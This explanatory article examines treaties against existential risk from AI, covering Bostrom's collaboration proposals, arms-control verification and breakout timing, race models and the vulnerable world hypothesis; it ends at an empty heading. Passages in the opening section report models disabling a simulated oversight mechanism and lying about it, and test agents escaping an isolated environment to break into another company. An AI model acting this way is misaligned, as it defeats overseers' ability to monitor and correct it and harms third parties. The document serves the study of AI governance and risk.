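# Treaties against existential risk from AI: Bostrom's proposals, the arms control record and the problem of verification

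## Superintelligence, treaties and verification in brief

A treaty against existential risk from AI would limit the development of artificial intelligence so that nobody builds a system that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. No such treaty is in force. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence. He has proposed principles for AI development, conditions under which a restriction might stay stable, and a model of world governance, but other people have written the treaty drafts. The nearest precedents are the agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, in which states that distrusted one another tried to limit a dangerous technology.

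### Superintelligence and existential risk

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual tasks, including scientific research and strategic planning. Writers often distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which equals or surpasses people on all or almost all such tasks, and they usually expect AGI to come first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, still describes AGI as hypothetical.

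An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The term is Bostrom's. His first definition, from 2002, refers simply to humanity's "potential", as quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. His 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, refers to the potential for "desirable future development" in the text on the website *Existential Risk*. The longer wording makes it plain that a permanent worldwide tyranny would count even if humanity survived. The term excludes disasters from which humanity could recover, however many people they killed.

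Most of the dangers people associate with AI fall outside this definition. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list economic upheaval, new biological weapons and police-state surveillance among the large-scale risks, but judge that humanity could probably survive them. They worry most about an AI system capable enough to take power from humanity permanently.

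Researchers call this loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either extremely costly or impossible to regain. One reason to expect it is that developers cannot directly choose a system's goals. An automated process sets the numbers that determine the system's behaviour, of which there can be trillions, and Scher and colleagues point out that no one can adjust them by hand to give the system a chosen goal. The system may therefore learn a goal that only resembles the intended one. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. This error is harmless in a game, but the argument goes that it could be fatal in a system that outplans everyone who might correct it, because almost any goal is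 easier to reach if nobody switches the system off. In laboratory tests, models have resisted oversight in crude ways. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", they disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

Skeptics dispute different steps of this argument. Some hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, and others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a machine has no drive to preserve itself unless somebody builds one in. The evidence so far does not rule out these views. Loss of control would require AI systems to combine many abilities over long periods outside the laboratory, which Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 to be beyond current systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published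 in August, still describes the evidence as relating to component capabilities and not full loss of control.

Arguments that rely on monitoring have become harder to defend, though. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI realized only afterwards that its own agents were responsible. The incident was far from a permanent loss of control, but monitoring was supposed to catch this kind of behaviour.

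Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. Most respondents put the chance lower. The case for a treaty doesn't need a high probability, since a 10% chance of extinction would justify great sacrifices, but the probability can't be negligible, because a treaty would require such sacrifices. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, concede that it would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and open some routes to authoritarian power.

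### Why one state's restraint may not be enough

If the American government ordered its own companies to pause AI development, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These rough figures measure the time a rival needs to reach the present frontier, and nobody knows how far superintelligence lies beyond it.

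Whatever the exact numbers, a state that stops alone gives up the economic and military advantages of leading and remains exposed to whatever its rivals build, since the danger from a superintelligence outside human control would cross borders. So each government may carry on even if all of them would prefer that everybody stopped, which is a collective action problem. It gets worse under a race dynamic, in which each developer cuts safety for fear that a rival will finish first. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him.

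A treaty is meant to break the deadlock by making each state's restraint conditional on everyone else's. A government fully convinced of the danger does not want to build superintelligence and mainly needs assurance that others have stopped. A half-convinced government might be tempted to continue in secret while its rivals stand still, and assurance alone won't prevent that. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, which is why *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the premise that countries need justified confidence in one another's compliance and will not trust each other to police themselves.

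### The parts of an arms control treaty

In an invented example, two neighbouring rivals, Arland and Borea, agree to keep no more than 100 long-range missiles each. That cap is the obligation. Each state then makes a declaration listing its missiles, the bases that hold them and the factory that builds them. Borea's factory also makes rockets for launching weather satellites, so the treaty can't simply close it. The factory is dual use, meaning that it has both permitted civilian uses and forbidden or dangerous ones.

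A declaration is only a claim, and verification is the means by which each party checks the other's claims. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes it as gathering and analyzing information in order to judge whether parties comply. The online teaching unit *Verification and implementation* lists the usual tools:

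- baseline inspections, which establish what is there at the start;
- routine inspections on a regular schedule;
- challenge inspections, which a party can demand at short notice when it suspects cheating; and
- satellites and other sensors that watch from a distance.

Arland's inspectors count Borea's missiles once at the start, return to the factory every thirteen weeks, and may demand entry to any suspicious site with two days' notice. Borea's inspectors have the same rights in Arland. UNIDIR notes that this kind of reciprocity is the rule, because every state wants as much access to the others as possible but will probably get only as much as it is willing to grant.

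Imperfect inspections can still be useful, because a cheating state can't be sure that its work will escape notice, or for how long, and each extra source of information adds to its doubt. But verification does little to deter a state that doesn't mind being discovered. Inspectors also have no legal right to enter a state that never signed the treaty, so they couldn't demand access if a third country, Calder, started building its own missiles.

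Enforcement is what the other parties do to a state they find in breach, and it ranges from publicity and sanctions to force. The legal scholar Treasa Dunworth (2019) includes among the possible responses withdrawal from the treaty, its termination, and countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that international law allows a state to take against another state's breach. Verification can't substitute for enforcement, and much of the technical work on AI agreements explicitly leaves enforcement out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, treats it as out of scope and assumes that key decision-makers are already committed to cooperation.

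Arland and Borea may each lawfully withdraw after six months' notice. A state that wants more missiles might still prefer to stay and cheat secretly, because open withdrawal would alarm its neighbours and release its rival from the cap.

Such a state may attempt a breakout, which is a dash to the forbidden capability, timed to finish before anyone can respond. Say that 50 extra missiles would let Borea destroy Arland's whole force in a surprise attack, and that its factory can convert five satellite rockets a week. Breakout then takes ten weeks. With thirteen weeks between inspections, Borea can start the day after the inspectors leave and finish before they return. If they come every four weeks instead, they find the work after four weeks at most. Arland needs another four weeks to respond, so it acts by week eight, with two weeks to spare. The general condition is:

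time to detect + time to respond < time to break out

Every term on both sides can change. For example, a bigger factory shortens breakout, and a hesitant government takes longer to respond. UNIDIR also says that detection must come early enough for the other parties to act, though it adds that even late detection helps them respond. Late detection may not help with AI. Arland can still build defences after it discovers Borea's new missiles, but if Scher and colleagues are right that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human interests) would be an irreversible threat, discovering it after completion would help little.

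### What a treaty on AI could count

Inspectors can count missiles, but an AI model is software, so treaty drafters have looked for something physical to inspect in the way developers produce it.

Today's models are neural networks, large webs of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is stored as a number, and these numbers are the main part of what engineers call the model weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which software repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's mistakes on enormous numbers of examples of text, pictures or sound. A training run is the computation that produces a model. According to Bengio and colleagues, its first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

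Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, happens every time somebody asks it a question. Answering a single question takes far less computing than training did. The weights are a very large file. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Nothing in the missile treaty corresponds to this, because Borea can't copy a missile the way it could copy a file.

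Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 4 × 10⁹ seconds for that, or about 127 years. Ten thousand such chips, running continuously, would need less than five days. Real runs are less efficient. Compute is of interest because a developer who wants a large model soon needs thousands of expensive chips, and inspectors have some hope of finding those.

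Total FLOP is still only a proxy for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a limit on training compute because the better alternative, international approval of a detailed argument that a given system is safe, is hard to specify while AI safety science is so undeveloped. The proxy may also be getting worse. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refining models after initial training and from giving them more computing time in use, and a cap on initial training would miss both. Chips are also dual use. The same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, so inspectors who find them still have to determine how they are being used.

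### Four questions for any agreement

Agreements about missiles, germs and computer chips look very different on paper. Four questions make them comparable.

1. **What does the agreement limit?** It may be an object, an activity such as testing, or a purpose. Inspectors can count objects, but they have to infer a purpose.
2. **How do the parties check compliance?** They may rely on declarations, inspections, satellites, their own spies or nothing at all.
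3. **How soon would they find cheating?** The answer means little until someone compares it with the time a breakout would take.
4. **What happens then?** A public complaint may be enough to correct a faulty declaration. A state that is weeks away from superintelligence would call for something much faster and stronger, and the other parties would have to be willing to do it.

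## Bostrom in 2014: early collaboration and a shared principle

In chapters 5 and 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains why a race to superintelligence could end with a single winner, and why the competitors should start collaborating long before then. The book contains no treaty text. His papers from 2013 (with two colleagues) and 2017 examine the race more closely, and one of their results complicates the case for a treaty that relies on inspection.

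### A race with one winner

Bostrom calls a project's lead a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough for the project to dominate the world. Whether the leading AI project would gain one depends on its head start and on the length of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

To gauge typical head starts, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The gap between first and second ranged from about one month, for putting a person in space, to about 60 months, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. For the atomic bomb it was 49 months. Leads like these would be decisive if the takeoff lasted days, but if it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

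The cases in between are less obvious. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. Progress may speed up sharply at what Bostrom calls the crossover point, where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers do. If the leader needs nine months to reach that point and only three more to reach strong superintelligence, it finishes in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover point.

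A winner could use its lead to create a singleton, which Bostrom defines as a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. Under this definition, a singleton could be a world government, a single dominant AI, or a strong set of global norms with effective means of enforcing them. A treaty system might therefore qualify if it solved all the major coordination problems between states, but a treaty that dealt only with AI would not.

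The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to take over the world. Bostrom thinks human organizations have several reasons to hold back from conquest, including its cost and each conspirator's fear that a smaller faction will push him out next. A superintelligent AI acting as a single agent might have none of these inhibitions. The AI could then win the race itself, and the government that built it would lose along with everyone else.

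### Watching rival projects

Bostrom expected governments to start monitoring AI projects once respected scientists believed that superintelligence might be near. A state might then nationalize a promising project on its own territory or steal a foreign one. It might also destroy a foreign project if the host country had no effective deterrent.

The difficulty of monitoring depends on its purpose. A government that only wants to know who is ahead can watch a few well-funded projects. One that wants to stop all unauthorized work has to search much more widely, because many small groups can make some progress. Bostrom wrote that AI research needs only a personal computer, and that some of the theory needs only pen and paper. Training leading models now takes more than a personal computer, but some of the research behind them still does not.

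Bostrom also suggested monitoring researchers. Most capable researchers with a long-standing interest in general AI have published papers, spoken at conferences or written to colleagues, so an intelligence agency could map their network. A project that was secret from the beginning would be harder to find because it could pass as ordinary software development. Only skilled analysts reading its code could tell the difference, which would limit how many suspects could be checked. Bostrom hoped that reliable lie detection might make checking easier. He also thought that agencies might miss a breakthrough, or see it coming and fail to persuade their political leaders.

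The watched party hasn't agreed to any of this, so it isn't verification in the treaty sense. The two chapters cover agreements in much less detail. Bostrom mentions that a deal between all the competitors could stop them from cutting back on safety, but that problems of bargaining or enforcement might prevent such a deal. He does not work out how parties would overcome those problems.

### A joint project, begun early

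Bostrom recommended collaboration because it would reduce haste, leave more money and time for safety, and make developers readier to share ideas about controlling their systems. It would also lower the risk of violence. In a winner-takes-all race, a lagging state might attack its rival's project in desperation, and the leading state, expecting this, might strike first. But Bostrom thought most of the expected harm from competition would come from neglected precautions.

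A broad collaboration would also probably spread the benefits more widely. Each sponsor would insist on at least its own share, and having more sponsors would leave fewer outsiders to provide for. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, adds Bostrom's point that compromise may be easier than people expect, because someone who already has a great deal gains little from having more. Extra wealth might matter more to such people if future technology gave them new things to buy, such as extra years of life.

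The most ambitious version is an international project to build superintelligence. Bostrom noted that this could work even if nobody could monitor every rival, since a well-funded joint project might outpace competitors that had to stay small to avoid detection. Precedents such as the Large Hadron Collider and the International Space Station are not very encouraging, because their members mostly wanted to share costs and the stakes for national security were far lower. A state that expected to win alone might refuse to join, and a member state might pass the project's discoveries to a secret programme at home.

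To prevent such leaks, the project might need nearly infeasible security, with its staff and computers almost completely cut off from the world. It would also need trust. Bostrom illustrates how scarce trust can be with the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Ronald Reagan offered to share the technology of his planned missile defence with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

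Bostrom wanted collaboration to begin early. While nobody knows who will lead, every party has a reason to accept fair terms, because it might end up needing them. Once a state is clearly ahead, accepting those terms means giving something up. But few governments will commit to an expensive project before they think it is important. By 2025 the best moment had probably passed, at least between the United States and China, since Scher and colleagues could already estimate the American lead at about six months. That lead doesn't settle who would build superintelligence first, but it gives the two governments different bargaining positions.

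For the early stage, Bostrom proposed the common good principle, which holds that nobody should develop superintelligence except to benefit humanity as a whole, guided by ethical ideals that most people share. He hoped that developers would endorse it while doing so still required little sacrifice.

The principle is a very weak restriction. It limits only a developer's purpose, and it includes no procedure for checking whether developers mean what they say and no penalty for those that don't. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, agreed that the principle was worth teaching to AI researchers but doubted that it added much, since people had long called for values to guide the design and governance of technology. He also complained that Bostrom identified the importance of collaboration without explaining how to achieve it. For instance, Bostrom liked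 the idea of competitors holding stakes in one another but did not say what would induce companies in a competitive market to do this.

Even before a treaty, governments that have publicly accepted the principle that superintelligence should benefit everyone might find it harder to defend a secret national project. The effect is modest and depends on somebody discovering the project.

### How much depends on speed

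Brundage raised a more basic objection in comments published with *Superintelligence 28*. He argued that many of Bostrom's proposals assume that AI has low recalcitrance, meaning that a given amount of effort produces a large improvement. A highly secretive international project makes much more sense if one group could suddenly leap ahead than if building advanced AI takes long, incremental work by thousands of people.

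Brundage's review cites several reasons to doubt a sudden leap. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental tools, so no single project could improve all of them vastly faster than the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more funding reliably speeds up a technology, which weakens the assumption that an AI able to work on its own design would improve explosively. Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, suggested that growing complexity might stall AI research. None of this proves that takeoff would be slow, and Brundage thought Bostrom had shown that a rapid intelligence explosion was worth taking seriously.

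Slow progress would help treaty inspectors by lengthening the time a violator needs to break out. But Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to involve several projects at once, and the treaty would have to cover all of them. A joint project in near-total isolation mainly addresses a fast takeoff, in which inspectors might have no time to act.

### A model of the race

Carl Shulman had connected AI with arms control in 2009, in a paper called *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*. Four years later he helped to turn the race dynamic into mathematics. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

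- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. A high *µ* means that ability matters a lot compared with corner-cutting.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. With probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster.
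- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the follower has to choose a level just below *s* − Δ, and since its AI would then work with about that probability, *s* − Δ is also its expected payoff. If it accepts second place, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the follower receives 1 − *e* when it does, for an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking brings no gain as long as

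*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it goes up to that limit:

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the risk drops to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety and still win. The same team wins in all three cases. The follower never builds anything, but the danger comes from what it would do if the leader took more care.

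More competitors usually make things worse. When everyone's capability is public, *µ* is 1 and enmity is 1, the average gap between the best two teams is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. The average risk rises from 67% to 83%. (There is an exception: if each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to come first.)

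Armstrong and colleagues concluded that rivals should merge their projects, share technology or agree on common aims. All of these would suit a treaty. A credible promise to share the benefits would reduce enmity as the model defines it, because a team would lose less by coming second.

### When knowledge makes the race worse

The table gives the average risk of disaster with two teams under three states of knowledge, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

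| Maximum capability *µ* | Enmity *e* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing has no particular reason to gamble. Once it learns that its capability is low, it may decide that recklessness is its only chance of winning. When two teams learn that they are almost level, the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. A team that learns it has a big lead can be more careful, but in the model this doesn't offset the added risk from close races.

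Complete ignorance is the safest condition in the models, but the bottom row shows a case in which public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues noted that this happens when enmity and the importance of capability are both low. Bostrom therefore overstates the result in *Superintelligence* when he calls the models "unequivocal" that information is, in expectation, bad.

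Taken at face value, the result would be a poor guide to an actual treaty, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements. It seems to count against inspections and declarations, which give states information about one another, but the teams in the model learn how close the race is and then do whatever suits them. Inspectors who confirm that both sides have stopped would change the race itself. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that coordination might let teams agree to leave the equilibrium.

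Treaty parties can't be completely ignorant either, because states have a fair idea of what their own developers can do. The realistic comparison is therefore between the last two columns, where disclosure can help or hurt. The real danger is that a treaty collapses after declarations have shown two hostile states that they are almost level. Each then knows that it could lose the lead if it delays at all for safety.

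Brundage thought the model too simple to fit reality well. It treats safety purely as a disadvantage, whereas customers may prefer careful companies, and an AI system that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. If so, competition and knowledge of a rival's progress would both be less harmful than the formulas imply.

### Openness about what?

A treaty does not have to require developers to disclose everything. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished between several things a developer might reveal, which have quite different effects.

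Publishing source code and scientific results spreads the ability to build advanced AI, which narrows the gap between competitors. Bostrom's main worry was that the leader would lose the option of pausing. Suppose a team has a working system but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. With a year's lead, it can do the work. If a dozen rivals are only weeks behind, at least one of them may go ahead without the controls. A close race also discourages safety methods that reduce performance. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use it and stay ahead.

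Wide access to the technology, however, makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits for itself, which was one of the reasons Elon Musk gave for founding OpenAI. It might also produce many AI systems that keep one another in check. Bostrom was skeptical of this, because developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw. He judged that a closer race would, on balance, increase existential risk. He was less concerned about openness at an early stage, since information published years in advance would probably have spread anyway.

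Bostrom, by contrast, considered openness about safety techniques clearly good, provided that it did not reveal too much else. He also generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, which can reassure competitors that they would gain something from a rival's success. Openness about capabilities was more difficult because it helps governments prepare but, as Bostrom acknowledged from the earlier model's result, may also intensify the race.

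This suggests that treaty inspectors should learn a good deal but pass on very little. In a note to the paper, Bostrom mentions a trusted neutral third party that could monitor progress at different organizations, help them coordinate at key moments and perhaps settle disputes. Such a body could certify that a laboratory was within an agreed limit without telling rivals how capable the laboratory's systems were. But the parties would have to trust the inspectors' conclusions without seeing all the evidence, and a state that suspected cheating would probably ask to see it.

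### Is the race a problem of trust?

Whether certified compliance would be enough depends on what governments want. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side most prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears the other will. Verification can remove that fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race whatever the other does, and knowing that the rival has stopped makes racing more attractive.

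An invented example shows the difference between the two. Two equally strong governments each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each receives 4. The winner of a race receives 5 if its superintelligence stays under control and 0 if it doesn't. The loser receives 0, and so does a government that holds back while the other races. Let *r* be a government's estimate of the probability of losing control. Its expected payoff is then 5(1 − *r*) if it races alone and half of that if both race.

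A government that puts *r* at 40% values racing alone at 3, which is less than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint. It should hold back if it is more than 60% confident that its rival will do the same, and good inspections might provide that confidence. A government that puts *r* at 10% values racing alone at 4.5, so it will race even if inspectors prove that the rival has stopped. The other parties would need a penalty worth more than 0.5 and a very good chance of catching it to change its mind. In this example, the dividing line is an *r* of 20%.

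The trust-dilemma argument therefore depends on governments being informed about the danger and responding to it rationally. The history Bostrom recounts gives some reason to doubt that they would. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one. It took several physicists and a letter signed by Albert Einstein to interest Franklin Roosevelt in the project, and both he and Harry Truman remained skeptical even after it had reached full scale. Bostrom also thought that industry might lobby against warnings about AI, or that the subject might become too disreputable for officials to take up.

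Better information might not produce agreement, because well-informed people still disagree about *r*. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, most AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. A government that used their estimate of *r* would rationally choose to race in the example above.

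## Bostrom in 2019: inspection and enforcement in a vulnerable world

Bostrom's 2014 book left open how states that had agreed to hold back would make one another comply. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) came closer to an answer, which was a global institution strong enough to inspect any state and overrule it. However, the paper is about dangerous inventions in general and discusses the race to superintelligence only in an endnote.

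### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray balls are inventions that are moderately harmful or have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things. He thinks humanity has been lucky not to draw a black ball so far.

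Bostrom uses the atomic bomb to explain what he means by luck. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have found it too. No government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Extortionists, nihilists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen could each have destroyed a city.

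The hypothesis generalizes from this example. If technology keeps developing, humanity will eventually gain powers that are extremely likely to devastate civilization, unless the world first moves far enough away from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everybody condemns.
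- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest. A few actors, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose it because he wanted to know what might justify drastic political change, and a disaster doesn't have to be permanent to do that. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

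### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Why they do it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups | Mass destruction has become easy, and a few people want it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors, usually states | Each has an incentive to do something catastrophic | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer |
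| Type-2b | A great many ordinary actors | Each gains from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| Type-0 | Normally careful users | The technology has a hidden risk | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

A Type-2a vulnerability can exist even if every leader is sane. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could expect enough of their nuclear weapons to survive an attack for them to retaliate, largely because submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have suffered relatively little damage. Each government would then have had reason to strike because it feared that the other was about to.

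Accidents are harder to classify. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Bostrom imagines a similar uncertainty before the first nuclear test. Physicists calculate a 1% chance that the explosion will ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and they need ten more years to settle the question. They would presumably prefer to wait, but they might go ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom counts this as Type-2a, because rivalry drives them to take the risk. In a true Type-0 case, even perfectly coordinated sides would go ahead, because they would all believe that the benefits outweighed the harms.

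In note 29, Bostrom says that a race to develop superintelligence could also produce a Type-2a vulnerability. In unfavourable circumstances, a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. He cites the race model he developed with Armstrong and Shulman.

The classification matters because a treaty helps mainly with Type-2a. If every government wrongly judged a superintelligent system to be safe, the vulnerability would be Type-0. A treaty that let the parties build whatever they agreed was safe would not protect them, and they would need better safety science. If a small group could build such a system cheaply, the vulnerability would be Type-1, and agreements between governments would work only if those governments could control their own citizens.

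### Prohibition, inspection and a reserve arsenal

Bostrom mostly rejects a general halt to technology, because it would require nearly ending inventive activity everywhere, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he thinks it can make sense to give up particularly dangerous lines of work. For instance, he would discourage research into using lasers to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for bombs that are easier to build. A treaty limited to superintelligence would be a selective restraint of this sort.

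Caution by a single actor does little about Type-2a vulnerabilities, so Bostrom turns to global governance. He writes that once global governance is effective, the solution "becomes trivial", because the governing institution can prohibit all states from using the technology destructively. It would order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons, and would set up inspections as intrusive as necessary to guarantee that nobody rebuilt them. Alternatively, it could keep its own nuclear weapons as a buffer against breakout.

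Bostrom doesn't say how soon the inspectors would detect a violation, but the reserve arsenal would make speed less critical. If a state secretly built five bombs and the institution had a hundred, late detection would be bad but probably not decisive.

There is no obvious equivalent for AI. A nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody fires it, so an institution can hold one in reserve. An institution that kept a superintelligence in reserve without knowing how to control it would have created the danger it was meant to prevent. It could rely on conventional force instead, but it would have to use that force before a secret project was finished, so inspectors would still have to find the project in time.

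The prohibition would also need different wording. A state that launches a nuclear attack intends to destroy something, but the developer in note 29 hopes its system will work, so a rule against destructive use wouldn't stop that developer. The rule would have to cover building or launching the system, and somebody would have to decide when a system was safe enough to be exempt.

### Watching states and watching people

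Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious activity. The officers can then question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom notes that the tag's Orwellian name is intentional.

This mainly addresses Type-1 vulnerabilities. If one person could kill a billion people with equipment from a home laboratory, punishment afterwards would be useless, so the police would have to intervene while that person was still preparing. For Type-2a, where governments have an incentive to take the catastrophic action, Bostrom finds it less clear how watching citizens could help. It might make arms reductions easier to verify, but he thinks it equally plausible that strengthening states would make international conflict worse,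 as modern states' capacity to tax, conscript and spread propaganda did.

The two kinds of monitoring become linked when a state won't police dangerous technology within its borders. Bostrom's example is a biological weapon so powerful that a single malicious user could kill billions. A state that refused to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, would endanger everyone, much as a failed state endangers others by sheltering pirates and terrorists. An AI treaty can avoid requiring states to monitor their citizens as long as building superintelligence takes resources that only a state or a very large company has.

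### Why a treaty may come too late

Bostrom takes his main historical evidence from the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible. Eliminating all or most of the weapons would have greatly reduced the danger, and by his estimate the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on them. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He blames the lack of a global authority that could enforce a treaty and compel the disputants to compromise. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, similarly criticizes the liberal international order for prioritizing the maintenance of the nuclear order and never addressing the threat itself.

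Bostrom's endnotes qualify the example. Disarmament could not have removed the risk, because states could have built new weapons, and an agreement might also have had to cover conventional forces to keep the military balance stable. Nuclear weapons may have saved money overall by reducing other military spending. Bostrom also acknowledges that some prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability of nuclear war was always very low. A government that agreed with them might have kept its weapons because it thought they made it safer. The lack of disarmament may therefore partly reflect disagreement about the danger as well as a failure to coordinate.

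Bostrom calls the possibility that a greater danger would produce a greater will to agree "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization", since a more dangerous technology might also offer larger rewards for cheating or staying out of an agreement. Evidence from other international problems is mixed. In note 53 he says that the response to global warming does not inspire confidence, but that the Montreal Protocol successfully dealt with ozone depletion.

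Even governments that want an agreement need time to understand the danger, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. A few holdouts or domestic opponents can delay this for decades, and by the time one reluctant state is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind.

Suppose persuading governments takes one year, negotiations take four more, and recruiting and training inspectors takes another two. If the danger becomes obvious five years before the safeguards have to work, the safeguards will be two years late.

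Bostrom adds that a remedy might be needed before the danger becomes obvious. This might happen if the danger left room for denial, or if officials couldn't explain it without teaching people how to cause it. Superintelligence seems to fit the first case, since the only evidence that would convince every government might be a system that had already escaped human control.

A sufficiently powerful state could act faster by imposing a solution on everyone else. Bostrom points out in note 54 that if any state had that much power, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably exist already. For the world as it is, he recommends using times of relative peace to build stronger mechanisms for resolving international disputes.

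### The dangers of the remedy

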